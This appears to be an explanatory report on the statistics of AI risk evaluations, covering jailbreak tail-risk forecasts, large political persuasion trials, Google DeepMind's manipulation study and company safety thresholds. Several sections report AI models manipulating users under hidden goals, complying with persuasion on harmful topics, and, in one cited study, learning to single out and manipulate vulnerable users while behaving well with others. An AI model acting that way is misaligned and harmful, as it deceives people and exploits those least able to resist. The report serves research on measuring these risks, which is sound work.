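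Forecasts for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too high are safer than ones that are too low, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than tenfold, the rest must have been off by an average of more than 3,000-fold. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was below 2 percentage points.

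The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, but the study did not include such attackers. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so another sample from the same source could give a noticeably different forecast. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

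*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query more efficiently, then forecasts the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds a chosen danger level. That chance is 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of queries at or below that level. The researchers tested this on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the total to forecast the rest. If paraphrases of the same query ended up in both parts, this test was easier than forecasting for entirely new queries.

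These methods suit tests of safeguards, where a computer can generate thousands of similar queries cheaply. Experts chose the 96 tasks in AISI's cyber suite, so they are not a random sample, and five attempts per task are too few to measure a success rate of 0.1%. A thousand runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost $168,000 and cover only one network.

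## Political persuasion across 707 issues

Persuasion studies can be much larger than laboratory or hacking trials, because a conversation takes minutes and people can take part from home. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. On average, the models moved people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who had initially disagreed, the most persuasive set-up moved opinions by 26 points. But even a study this large reveals little about any single issue, and averages don't show how many people changed their minds.

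### The average effects

The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with adults in the UK. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model instructed to persuade them of a set position, then rated the policy again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 different individuals.

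The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers also varied the models' instructions at random. The effect was 8.34 points when they told a model only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.60 points, or 27% more, when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Personalisation, which meant giving the AI information about the participant, such as their starting opinion or party, added only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

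The researchers tried several methods of personalisation and report that the gain never exceeded 1 point. The supplement lists 11 estimates, from −0.20 to 0.94. Random error would produce about this much variation if the true gain were 0.43 in every case (p ≈ 0.44), so the 0.94 estimate is not evidence that one method worked better than the others. But the confidence interval for that estimate extends to 1.8, so the data do not rule out a gain above 1 point for that method.

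The average gain from the information prompt hides more variation. In the third experiment, it depended on the model:

| Model | Effect with other prompts | Effect with the information prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 5.02 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.84 | 15.37 | 3.53 |
| Grok 3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.52 | 10.37 | 1.85 |

The researchers' preplanned interaction tests compared the newer models with the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 gained more from the prompt (p < 0.001). The paper also describes the result for the newer GPT-4o as significant, but the supplement gives p = 0.056.

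The average also hides how inaccurate some of the arguments were. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' factual claims accurate across all conversations, but only 45% of Grok 3's claims with the information prompt. The fact-checker's scores agreed well with those of two professionals.

### The most persuasive set-up and starting opinion

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination would be, basing the prediction for each conversation on data that excluded that conversation. They then measured the actual effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Because they selected these conversations using separate data, the winner's curse should not inflate the result.

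| | Everyone | People who initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average set-up | 9.4 points | 15.2 points |
| Most persuasive set-up | 15.9 points | 26.1 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 26.5 instead of 26.1 in their preprint. Both versions describe the figure as 74.3% higher than 15.2, which fits only 26.5, but the difference is too small to matter.

The pooled effect of 9.4 points is just over a third of the effect in the strongest cell of this table. If a third of the participants initially disagreed, the average effect on everyone else was about 6.5 points.

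Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because people who already agree have less room to rise. Suppose AI closed a fifth of the gap between each person's starting score and 100. A person at 25 would move 15 points and a person at 75 would move 5, even though the proportional effect is the same. Opponents may still matter more in practice, because they are the people a campaign needs to convert.

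### Why single issues are hard to measure

None of the supplement's 170 tables gives effects by issue. The third experiment had 19,812 participants and 697 policy positions, but only 5% of participants were in the control group. That is about 1.4 control participants per position, and roughly a quarter of positions would have had none.

The supplement's standard errors imply that, after allowing for starting opinion, people's final ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points with AI and 10 without it. For a position with 26 people in the AI group and 2 in the control group, the standard error of the effect is then

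√(15²/26 + 10²/2) = 7.7 points

If the true effect were 10 points on all 697 positions, random error alone would spread the estimates from about −14 to 34. A reader of these estimates might conclude that AI persuasion backfires on some issues and is extremely effective on others. Partial pooling, as in the laboratory trial with novices, would move most of the extreme estimates towards the average.

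If opinions in the control group drift by about the same amount on every issue, analysts can compare each issue with the whole control group, which lowers the standard error to about 3 points. They could also combine the positions into the 15 policy areas that the researchers used to choose them. Data from the first conversation in the first experiment are more promising than either option, because they cover only ten issues, with more than 2,000 persuasive conversations on each.

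### Methods for finding who responds most

The effect among people who initially disagreed is an example of a conditional average effect, the average effect for people with given characteristics. Statisticians write it as

τ(x) = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) among people with characteristics x

where Y₁ is a person's opinion after talking with AI and Y₀ is what it would have been otherwise. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but a randomised trial can estimate the average difference.

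This is easy for one characteristic and hard for many. Eight characteristics with three levels each define 6,561 groups, most of them nearly empty. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for the groups that matter:

1. It draws a random part of the data and splits it in half.
2. In one half, it repeatedly divides people by characteristics such as age or party, choosing the divisions that make the effects differ most.
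3. In the other half, it estimates the effect in each resulting group.
4. It repeats this many times and combines the results into an estimate for each set of characteristics.

The sample splitting protects against the winner's curse, as in the job-training example. The supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes an analysis of this kind.

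A causal forest can find a pattern that nobody predicted, such as a large effect among older people with little interest in politics. But if persuadability depends on something unrelated to the characteristics in the data, such as how tired people are, the forest will miss it. A division by age also does not show that age itself causes the difference, and estimates for unusual combinations of characteristics remain noisy.

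Researchers estimate sorted-group effects to answer a simpler question. They use one part of the data to predict who will respond most. They then rank the people in the other part by that prediction, divide them into, say, five equal groups, and estimate the average effect in each. They usually repeat this with many random splits, because a single split can give an unusually high or low estimate by chance.

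The result depends on how good the predictions are. Suppose individual effects follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10:

| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Average effect in the bottom fifth | Average effect in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 |
| 1 | −4 | 24 |

A large gap between the groups is good evidence that effects vary, but a small gap may only mean that the predictions were poor, so it doesn't support a claim that AI persuades everyone equally. The result for the top fifth is also an average, and a few people in that group could be persuaded far more than it suggests.

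### Why an average cannot show how many people moved

Suppose 30% of people support a policy without AI and 40% support it after talking with AI. It is tempting to say that AI persuaded 10% of people, but the true figure could be much higher. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Supports it without AI | Supports it with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports | Yes | Yes | a |
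| Moved towards the policy | No | Yes | b |
| Moved away from it | Yes | No | c |
| Never supports | No | No | d |

The trial measures support without AI, a + c = 30%, and support with AI, a + b = 40%. Subtracting the first from the second gives b − c = 10%.

No share can be negative. Since c is at least zero, b is at least 10%. Since a is at least zero, b is at most 40% and c is at most 30%. So AI moved between 10% and 40% of people towards the policy, and between 0% and 30% away from it. Reaching the upper limits would require AI to put off everyone who would otherwise have supported the policy. This is very unlikely, but the two percentages alone cannot exclude it.

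For any rates p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the bounds on the share moved towards the policy are

larger of 0 and (p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ smaller of p₁ and (1 − p₀)

A bigger trial would measure the 30% and the 40% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range between the bounds, because each person would still be observed either with AI or without it, not both.

Asking for people's opinions beforehand helps more. Suppose 30% supported the policy at the start, and nobody in the control group changed their mind. If 95% of the initial supporters and 16.4% of the others support it after talking with AI, overall support is again 40%. This shows that the conversations moved 11.5% of all people towards the policy and 1.5% away from it. In practice, some people in the control group change their answers too, so we can only bound these shares, but the bounds are much narrower than 10% to 40%.

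### Are persuasion effects uniform?

These problems would matter little if everyone responded to persuasion in roughly the same way. Several political scientists believe this is close to true. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertising and reported in the title of their 2020 article that the effects "are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". In his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues that new information moves people of different parties and backgrounds in the same direction by similar amounts.

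If people differed greatly in which arguments persuade them, microtargeting, or choosing messages to suit particular people, should make messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list a 2023 study by Tappin and others among those that found limited, context-dependent or no benefit. They interpret their own 0.43-point gain as support for theories that assume people vary little in how they respond to different messages.

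This is reasonable evidence about that kind of variation, but people can also differ in how persuadable they are overall. Suppose one message moves half of people by 20 points and the other half by 2, while another message moves them by 16 and 1. The first message works better on everyone, so personalisation gains nothing, even though that message moves some people ten times as much as others. Personalisation may also fail because the AI uses the information badly.

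The spread of the ratings suggests that effects varied from person to person. If AI had added the same number of points to everyone's rating, the standard deviation would have been the same in both groups. In the third experiment it was about 15 with AI and 10 without, which is possible only if individual effects had a standard deviation of at least 5 points. If the effects were unrelated to people's random changes of opinion, that standard deviation would be about 11. If the effects followed a bell curve with an average of 10 points, a standard deviation of 5 would mean that AI moved about 2% of people away from its position, and 11 would mean nearly 20%.

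Some of that variation comes from the limits of the scale and from mixing different models, prompts and issues. People may also answer less consistently after an argument. Still, conversations with AI don't seem to persuade everyone by exactly the same amount. The advertising experiments don't contradict this, because when the average effect is tiny, the differences between groups are usually tiny too.

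The evidence supports the narrower claim that knowing someone's age, party or education doesn't greatly help a campaign choose the right argument. The average effect of each argument is a good guide for that choice.

### Newer models on two issues

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 participants. They used only two issues, a $15 US minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and measured the share of people on each side. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a human campaign video raised it by 13.5.

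In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view:

| Model | Gain when arguing for the policy, to opponents | Gain when arguing against it, to supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 points | 11.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 points | 7.9 points |

The bounds imply that, on average over the two issues, at least 26% of the opponents who talked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up supporting a policy they would not otherwise have supported, though the confidence interval runs from 15% to 37%.

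All four models did better when arguing for the policies, which was the Democratic side in both cases. Chen and colleagues caution that the two columns describe different people, since participants were not randomly assigned to be opponents or supporters, and that the pattern could be due to the issues they chose.

The standard errors suggest that a headline saying AI persuades better towards the left would rest largely on one question about immigration. In this type of analysis, when two results differ by much more than chance, the standard error of their average is about half the gap between them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on immigration, the standard error was 12.1 points, which implies a gap of about 24 points between the two directions of persuasion. The other models' gaps on immigration were between about 13 and 20 points. On the minimum wage, the standard error was only 1.4 points for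 every model, which implies a gap of a few points at most.

The effects of the information prompt also differed between models. Averaged over all of them, it gave no advantage. But in the first experiment it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other three models gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points. An interaction test comparing GPT-4.1 with the rest gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.014 after correcting for the choice among four models. In the second experiment, GPT-5's effect dropped even more, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. The reduction for OpenAI's models therefore looks real. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok, but those gains in the first experiment were well within random error.

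### Signing petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The two experiments had 14,779 participants and used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Talking with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

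The effects on signing were fairly consistent across eight petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. AI also increased the number of times participants clicked a screen to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, by 2.3 clicks (p = 0.015), but this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. Leaving out one subgroup at a time is a simple way to check whether a pooled result depends on just one of them.

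AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. A check suggested that the limits of the opinion scale did not cause this difference. The analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but the result is plausible because someone who already agrees needs only a push to act. It also means that a study measuring only opinions could pick the wrong group as the most affected.

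The best strategy also depended on the outcome. The information prompt was among the most effective for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies in the second experiment for signing, at 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies achieved 23.7 points. A joint test of all eight showed that they differed by more than chance (p = 0.002), which is safer evidence of a difference than comparing the best with the worst.

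The researchers found no correlation between a set-up's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (r = 0.05 across 15 set-ups). With so few set-ups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The reversal in who responded is stronger evidence that changing minds and prompting action are different.

### When the average is the right number

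In a close election, the average effect is what matters, because every vote counts equally and a voter whom AI pushes away cancels one whom it wins over. The result is the same whether AI moves 10% of voters towards a candidate and none away, or 40% towards and 30% away.

A candidate who is losing 49.5% to 50.5% needs a net gain of just over 0.5% of voters to win. If a conversation wins over a net 5% of the people who have it, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign would have to reach just over a quarter of the electorate. Reaching that many people may be the hardest part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and it is unclear how many people would discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes without being paid.

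The assumption that 40% lasts is realistic. In the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Where the study also tested a short written message, the conversation initially had an effect of 8.8 points and the message 6.1, but after a month the effects were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0. An average measured straight after the conversation would therefore overstate both the effect on a later vote and the advantage of conversation over a leaflet.

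The average also has to be taken over the right people. Where elections are decided by constituency, extra votes in safe seats don't change who wins, so a campaign should care about the average among the voters it can reach in marginal seats. The participants in these studies were volunteers from an online panel, and changes in their policy opinions may not translate into votes.

For other harms, movements in opposite directions don't cancel out. If AI drives 20% of people towards one extreme and 20% towards the other, the average change is zero but the country is more divided. If it persuades one person in 10,000 to commit political violence, making thousands of others slightly more moderate doesn't undo the damage. A change that rare also wouldn't show up in an average of 9.4 points. The same is true of harm to vulnerable users outside politics. In these cases, researchers need to estimate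 how many people cross a dangerous threshold, and to recruit enough of the people most likely to cross it.

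## Manipulation by subject, country and kind of user

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants, covering three subjects in three countries. An AI model with a hidden goal was far better than written arguments at changing people's investment choices. It was somewhat better at changing which health supplement people preferred if instructed to manipulate them, and no better otherwise. An average over the subjects would have hidden this difference. Even a study this large provides little evidence about the people whom manipulation could hurt most, because researchers often cannot ethically recruit them.

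### The nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, then rated it again. In the policy experiments, the opinion was about a proposal such as a national minimum wage. In finance, people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements.

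Chance decided how each person learned about the subject:

- **Explicit steering:** the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the AI had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive.
- **Information cards:** there was no AI, only six cards that all favoured one side.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They also recorded two actions. One was making a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and the other was giving up or risking part of a bonus payment. The table shows the share of people with each outcome, and odds ratios relative to the cards with 95% confidence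 intervals.

| Outcome | Cards | Explicit steering | Odds ratio | Non-explicit steering | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 55% | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 46% | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 39% | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 15% | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |
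| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 42% | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 62% | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 19% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 60% | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 50% | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
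| Belief flipped | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 41% | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 21% | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Paid for a trial supply | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 10% | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

The intervals are not corrected for multiple tests, but Akbulut and colleagues did correct their significance tests. They first ran 24 overall tests to check whether each outcome varied between conditions and between countries. They then compared pairs of conditions and pairs of countries, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Of the 24 odds ratios in the table, 14 have intervals that exclude 1, and all 14 remained significant after correction.

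### What one pooled figure would have hidden

The table shows how often the AI flipped people's beliefs in each of three subjects without any instruction to manipulate. It also gives the average, with equal weight for each subject, which Google DeepMind could have published as a single number.

| | Rise in flipped beliefs over the cards, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 | 8 to 15 |
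| Policy | 14 | 8 to 20 |
| Finance | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| Health | −6 | −12 to 1 |

On policy, the AI was moderately better than written arguments, which is about what the average suggests. The effect in finance was more than twice as large, and in health the AI may have been worse than written arguments, even though the average is clearly above zero. The gap between finance and health is more than seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

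With explicit steering, the AI increased the two belief outcomes by about 16 points on average and the two actions by about 4. Averaging all four outcomes would have given a figure of 10 points, which understates the effect on beliefs and overstates the effect on actions.

It is less clear that people are easier to manipulate about money, because the odds ratios compare the AI with the cards, and the cards were not equally persuasive in each subject. With explicit steering, the AI strengthened beliefs less often in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Finance has by far the largest odds ratio because its cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people, compared with 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the health cards worked well because they imitated reviews from a focus group. They also suspect that the model's safeguards on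 health made it less engaging, since participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. A fourth group that received no information would have shown how much of the difference came from the cards.

### Differences between countries

All 12 tests for differences between countries were significant after correction. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and policy, for example, people in India were more likely to take the actions, but their beliefs strengthened less often.

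However, these tests combined everyone in a country, including those who only read the cards. They show that people in India answered differently, but not that AI affected them differently. If 40% of people in one country and 10% in another donated, regardless of whether they talked with AI or read cards, the test would find a large difference between the countries even though AI had no effect in either.

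The right comparison is an interaction test of whether the gap between AI and cards differs between countries. The paper does not report the AI's effect in each country, although its data could provide rough estimates. Each experiment had about 1,100 people, so the effect on flipped beliefs for one subject in one country would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two countries would have a margin of about 15 points. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not generalise to another. The warning is sensible, but their published country tests do not measure how much the AI's effect varies between countries.

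### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues also used a second AI model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well it succeeds, and that developers should measure both.

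The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. In policy, explicit steering flipped 3 points more beliefs, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 9, so a moderate increase is still possible. In health, it clearly flipped more beliefs, 55% instead of 41%. The researchers did not count the techniques in health or finance, because they had validated the AI judge only on policy conversations.

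The researchers also looked at which techniques were associated with success. Beliefs changed less often when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. None of the techniques was significantly associated with people's actions. These correlations don't show which techniques work, because the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, and errors like these usually make a real relationship look weaker.

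### How Google reported the result at launch

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, four months before the full study. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) summarised the manipulation result in one sentence, stating that the model was more effective than a baseline without AI, but "shows no significant uplift versus prior models" and did not reach the company's alert thresholds.

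Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave more detail. The test had 610 participants, all in the UK, and the actions it measured were petitions and donations, as in the later policy experiments. It therefore seems to have left out finance, where the full study found the largest effects. The report also disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a finding the model card omitted. Google DeepMind wrote that it had seen no evidence that this made the model more effective.

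Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, dispute that reading in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They point out that Google's estimated odds of flipping a belief were more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for its predecessor, with very wide error bars. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model really was more persuasive and the test had too few data points to prove it. They are right about the sample size, because a study that cannot distinguish a doubling from no change does not support a reassuring statement about "no significant uplift". But their own conclusion also relies on noisy estimates, and they single out a striking one, which the winner's curse may have inflated.

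When Google published the full study, Google DeepMind (2026) described such experiments as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section of about 15 pages on manipulation. That is enough space to give results by subject and country, unlike one sentence in a model card.

### Carrying a result to another population

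A trial's average effect can be wrong for a new population simply because the mix of people is different. If researchers know the effect in each group, they can correct for this by reweighting the average by each group's share of the new population.

Suppose a trial has 800 people under 50 and 200 people who are 50 or older. AI increases the share who make a bad investment by 5 percentage points in the younger group and 20 in the older one, for an average of 8 points. In a country where half of adults are 50 or older, the predicted average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 points.

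The prediction is good only if people of the same age respond the same way in both places. If the effect also depends on trust in banks, and trust differs between the countries, the researchers have to measure trust and reweight for it too. They have to do the measuring before the experiment, since a conversation with AI could change the answers. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes to AI, their financial knowledge and their concern for their health, but only at the end. The AI, the task and the outcome also have to be the same in both places.

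Reweighting becomes unreliable when a group is rare in the trial. With only ten older people among 1,000, each of them would count as much as 99 younger ones in the prediction for the new country. If the trial had no older people, half of the formula would be missing. The effect on them could in principle be anything from −100 to 100 points, so the average for the new country could be anything from −47.5 to 52.5. Recruiting more young people would not narrow that range. Analysts can fill the gap only by assuming that older people respond like some group the trial did include.

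A missing group affects the average much less if it is small. If it made up 2% of the new population and the effect on everyone else was 5 points, the average would have to be between 2.9 and 6.9 points. Researchers could therefore report a fairly accurate average for the whole country without knowing the effect on that 2%.

Reweighting for the mix of people also cannot correct for a change of setting. Akbulut and colleagues compared AI with cards and found that AI had only a weak effect on donations to an invented organisation, requested after a conversation about a policy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and found that AI was nearly three times as effective at raising money for Save the Children, a real and famous charity. The two results do not conflict, because the studies used different comparisons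 and asked for money in different settings.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign has access to the technology. This is a reasonable objection to predicting election results from online experiments. It is weaker evidence against rare harms to individuals, which could be serious without changing an election or attracting much notice.

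### Topics that human trials avoid

Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI persuades volunteers to commit violence, so FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured only whether models would try. It asked models to argue for 600 positions in six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. A second AI model played the person to be persuaded, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion.

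An average over the six categories would be almost useless. If they were equally large, a model that argued for everything except crime would score 83%, and one that argued for crime as well would score 100%. The average would also give an argument that light travels faster than sound the same weight as an argument for kidnapping.

Results for the most harmful category differed widely between models. In the 2025 test, even the cautious Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in about 30% of these cases. By February 2026, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates near zero, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models now have successors.

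Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended on the settings. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. With a plainer prompt, the rate was 75%. Someone who wants propaganda can choose whichever setting works, so the highest rate is most relevant to deliberate misuse. An average over settings would better estimate what ordinary users encounter.

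A high rate of attempts does not show that anyone would be persuaded. Kowal and colleagues argue that attempts still matter, because even a low success rate could cause serious harm on such topics, and because a message that fails with test subjects may influence more vulnerable people. Trials on less dangerous false beliefs give some idea of what success might look like. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower average belief, but arguing against the theory produced more large changes. Two treatments can therefore both have substantial average effects but differ in how often they greatly change someone's belief. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability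 to promote the theories.

### A vulnerable 2%

A model could also treat vulnerable users differently from other users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

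The experiment showed that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any commercial model behaves this way. Its models and users were both far simpler than today's. More recent work has made progress on related questions, such as which topics models will argue about and how much they change ordinary people's beliefs. But Akbulut and colleagues list techniques that exploit vulnerable populations as a subject for future research.

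A broad trial would probably miss such targeting. Suppose 10% of people make some harmful decision without AI, and AI raises that rate to 60% among the vulnerable 2% but has no effect on anyone else. The overall rate then rises from 10% to 11%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes nearly 15,000 people per arm. A trial of only vulnerable people would need fewer than 20 per arm.

But such a trial would expose people to a harm they may be especially vulnerable to. Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to give proper consent, and an explanation afterwards may not undo the damage. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defend causing real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements and explained the deception at the end. To protect participants, they also limited how aggressively they prompted the AI, so their trial may understate what a malicious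 user could achieve even with ordinary people.

### Simulated users and usage data

Simulated users avoid these limits, because nobody gets hurt. Akbulut and colleagues compared them with real participants in the policy conversations:

| Responses with a manipulative technique | Real participants | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |

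The simulation correctly showed that explicit steering leads to more manipulation, but its rates were more than twice the real ones in both conditions. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often real people encounter manipulation.

Simulated users are unreliable for measuring whether manipulation succeeds. Kowal and colleagues argue that language models cannot reliably imitate how people's beliefs change. Akbulut and colleagues could check their simulations against real conversations, but researchers cannot do this for groups they cannot recruit. The simulated users in that study varied only in expertise and in resistance to the AI's suggestions, and a simulated user with little knowledge and resistance is a poor substitute for someone who is suicidal or has delusions.

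Records of real conversations include vulnerable users. If manipulation caused serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people would probably include no cases, but ten million conversations would contain about 1,000. An automated detector that caught 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 101,000, of which only 900 would be real cases. People would have to read the flagged conversations, which are private and often distressing, to identify the real cases.

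Usage data also have no control group. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may already be getting worse, so a developer can't conclude from a bad outcome afterwards that the AI caused it. The records also usually end before the outcome is known. A developer could learn more by randomly giving some users a safer version of the model and comparing the two groups' outcomes. That would be easier to justify than deliberately exposing people to manipulation, but only if the developer had no good reason to give everyone the safer version immediately.

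## How safety thresholds and reporting rules treat the strongest result

AI companies use tests like these to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they plan to add those safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies whether a model's average result or its strongest one should count. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger, even though the measured uplift was slightly below the highest level it considered acceptable.

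### Whose uplift counts

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks or for manipulating the public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and cyber. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion separately, partly by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers all three areas.

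| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Novices with a basic relevant background, creating a known threat | Actors with low to medium resources, in set scenarios |
| New biological weapons | A well-resourced team, from design to release | Experts, or a model working without people | No separate level |
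| Cyber | No threshold | Mainly what the model can do by itself | Attackers carrying out high-impact attacks |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Changes in people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |

States hardly appear in the table. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Its current threshold for new weapons instead refers to a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and it covers only weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

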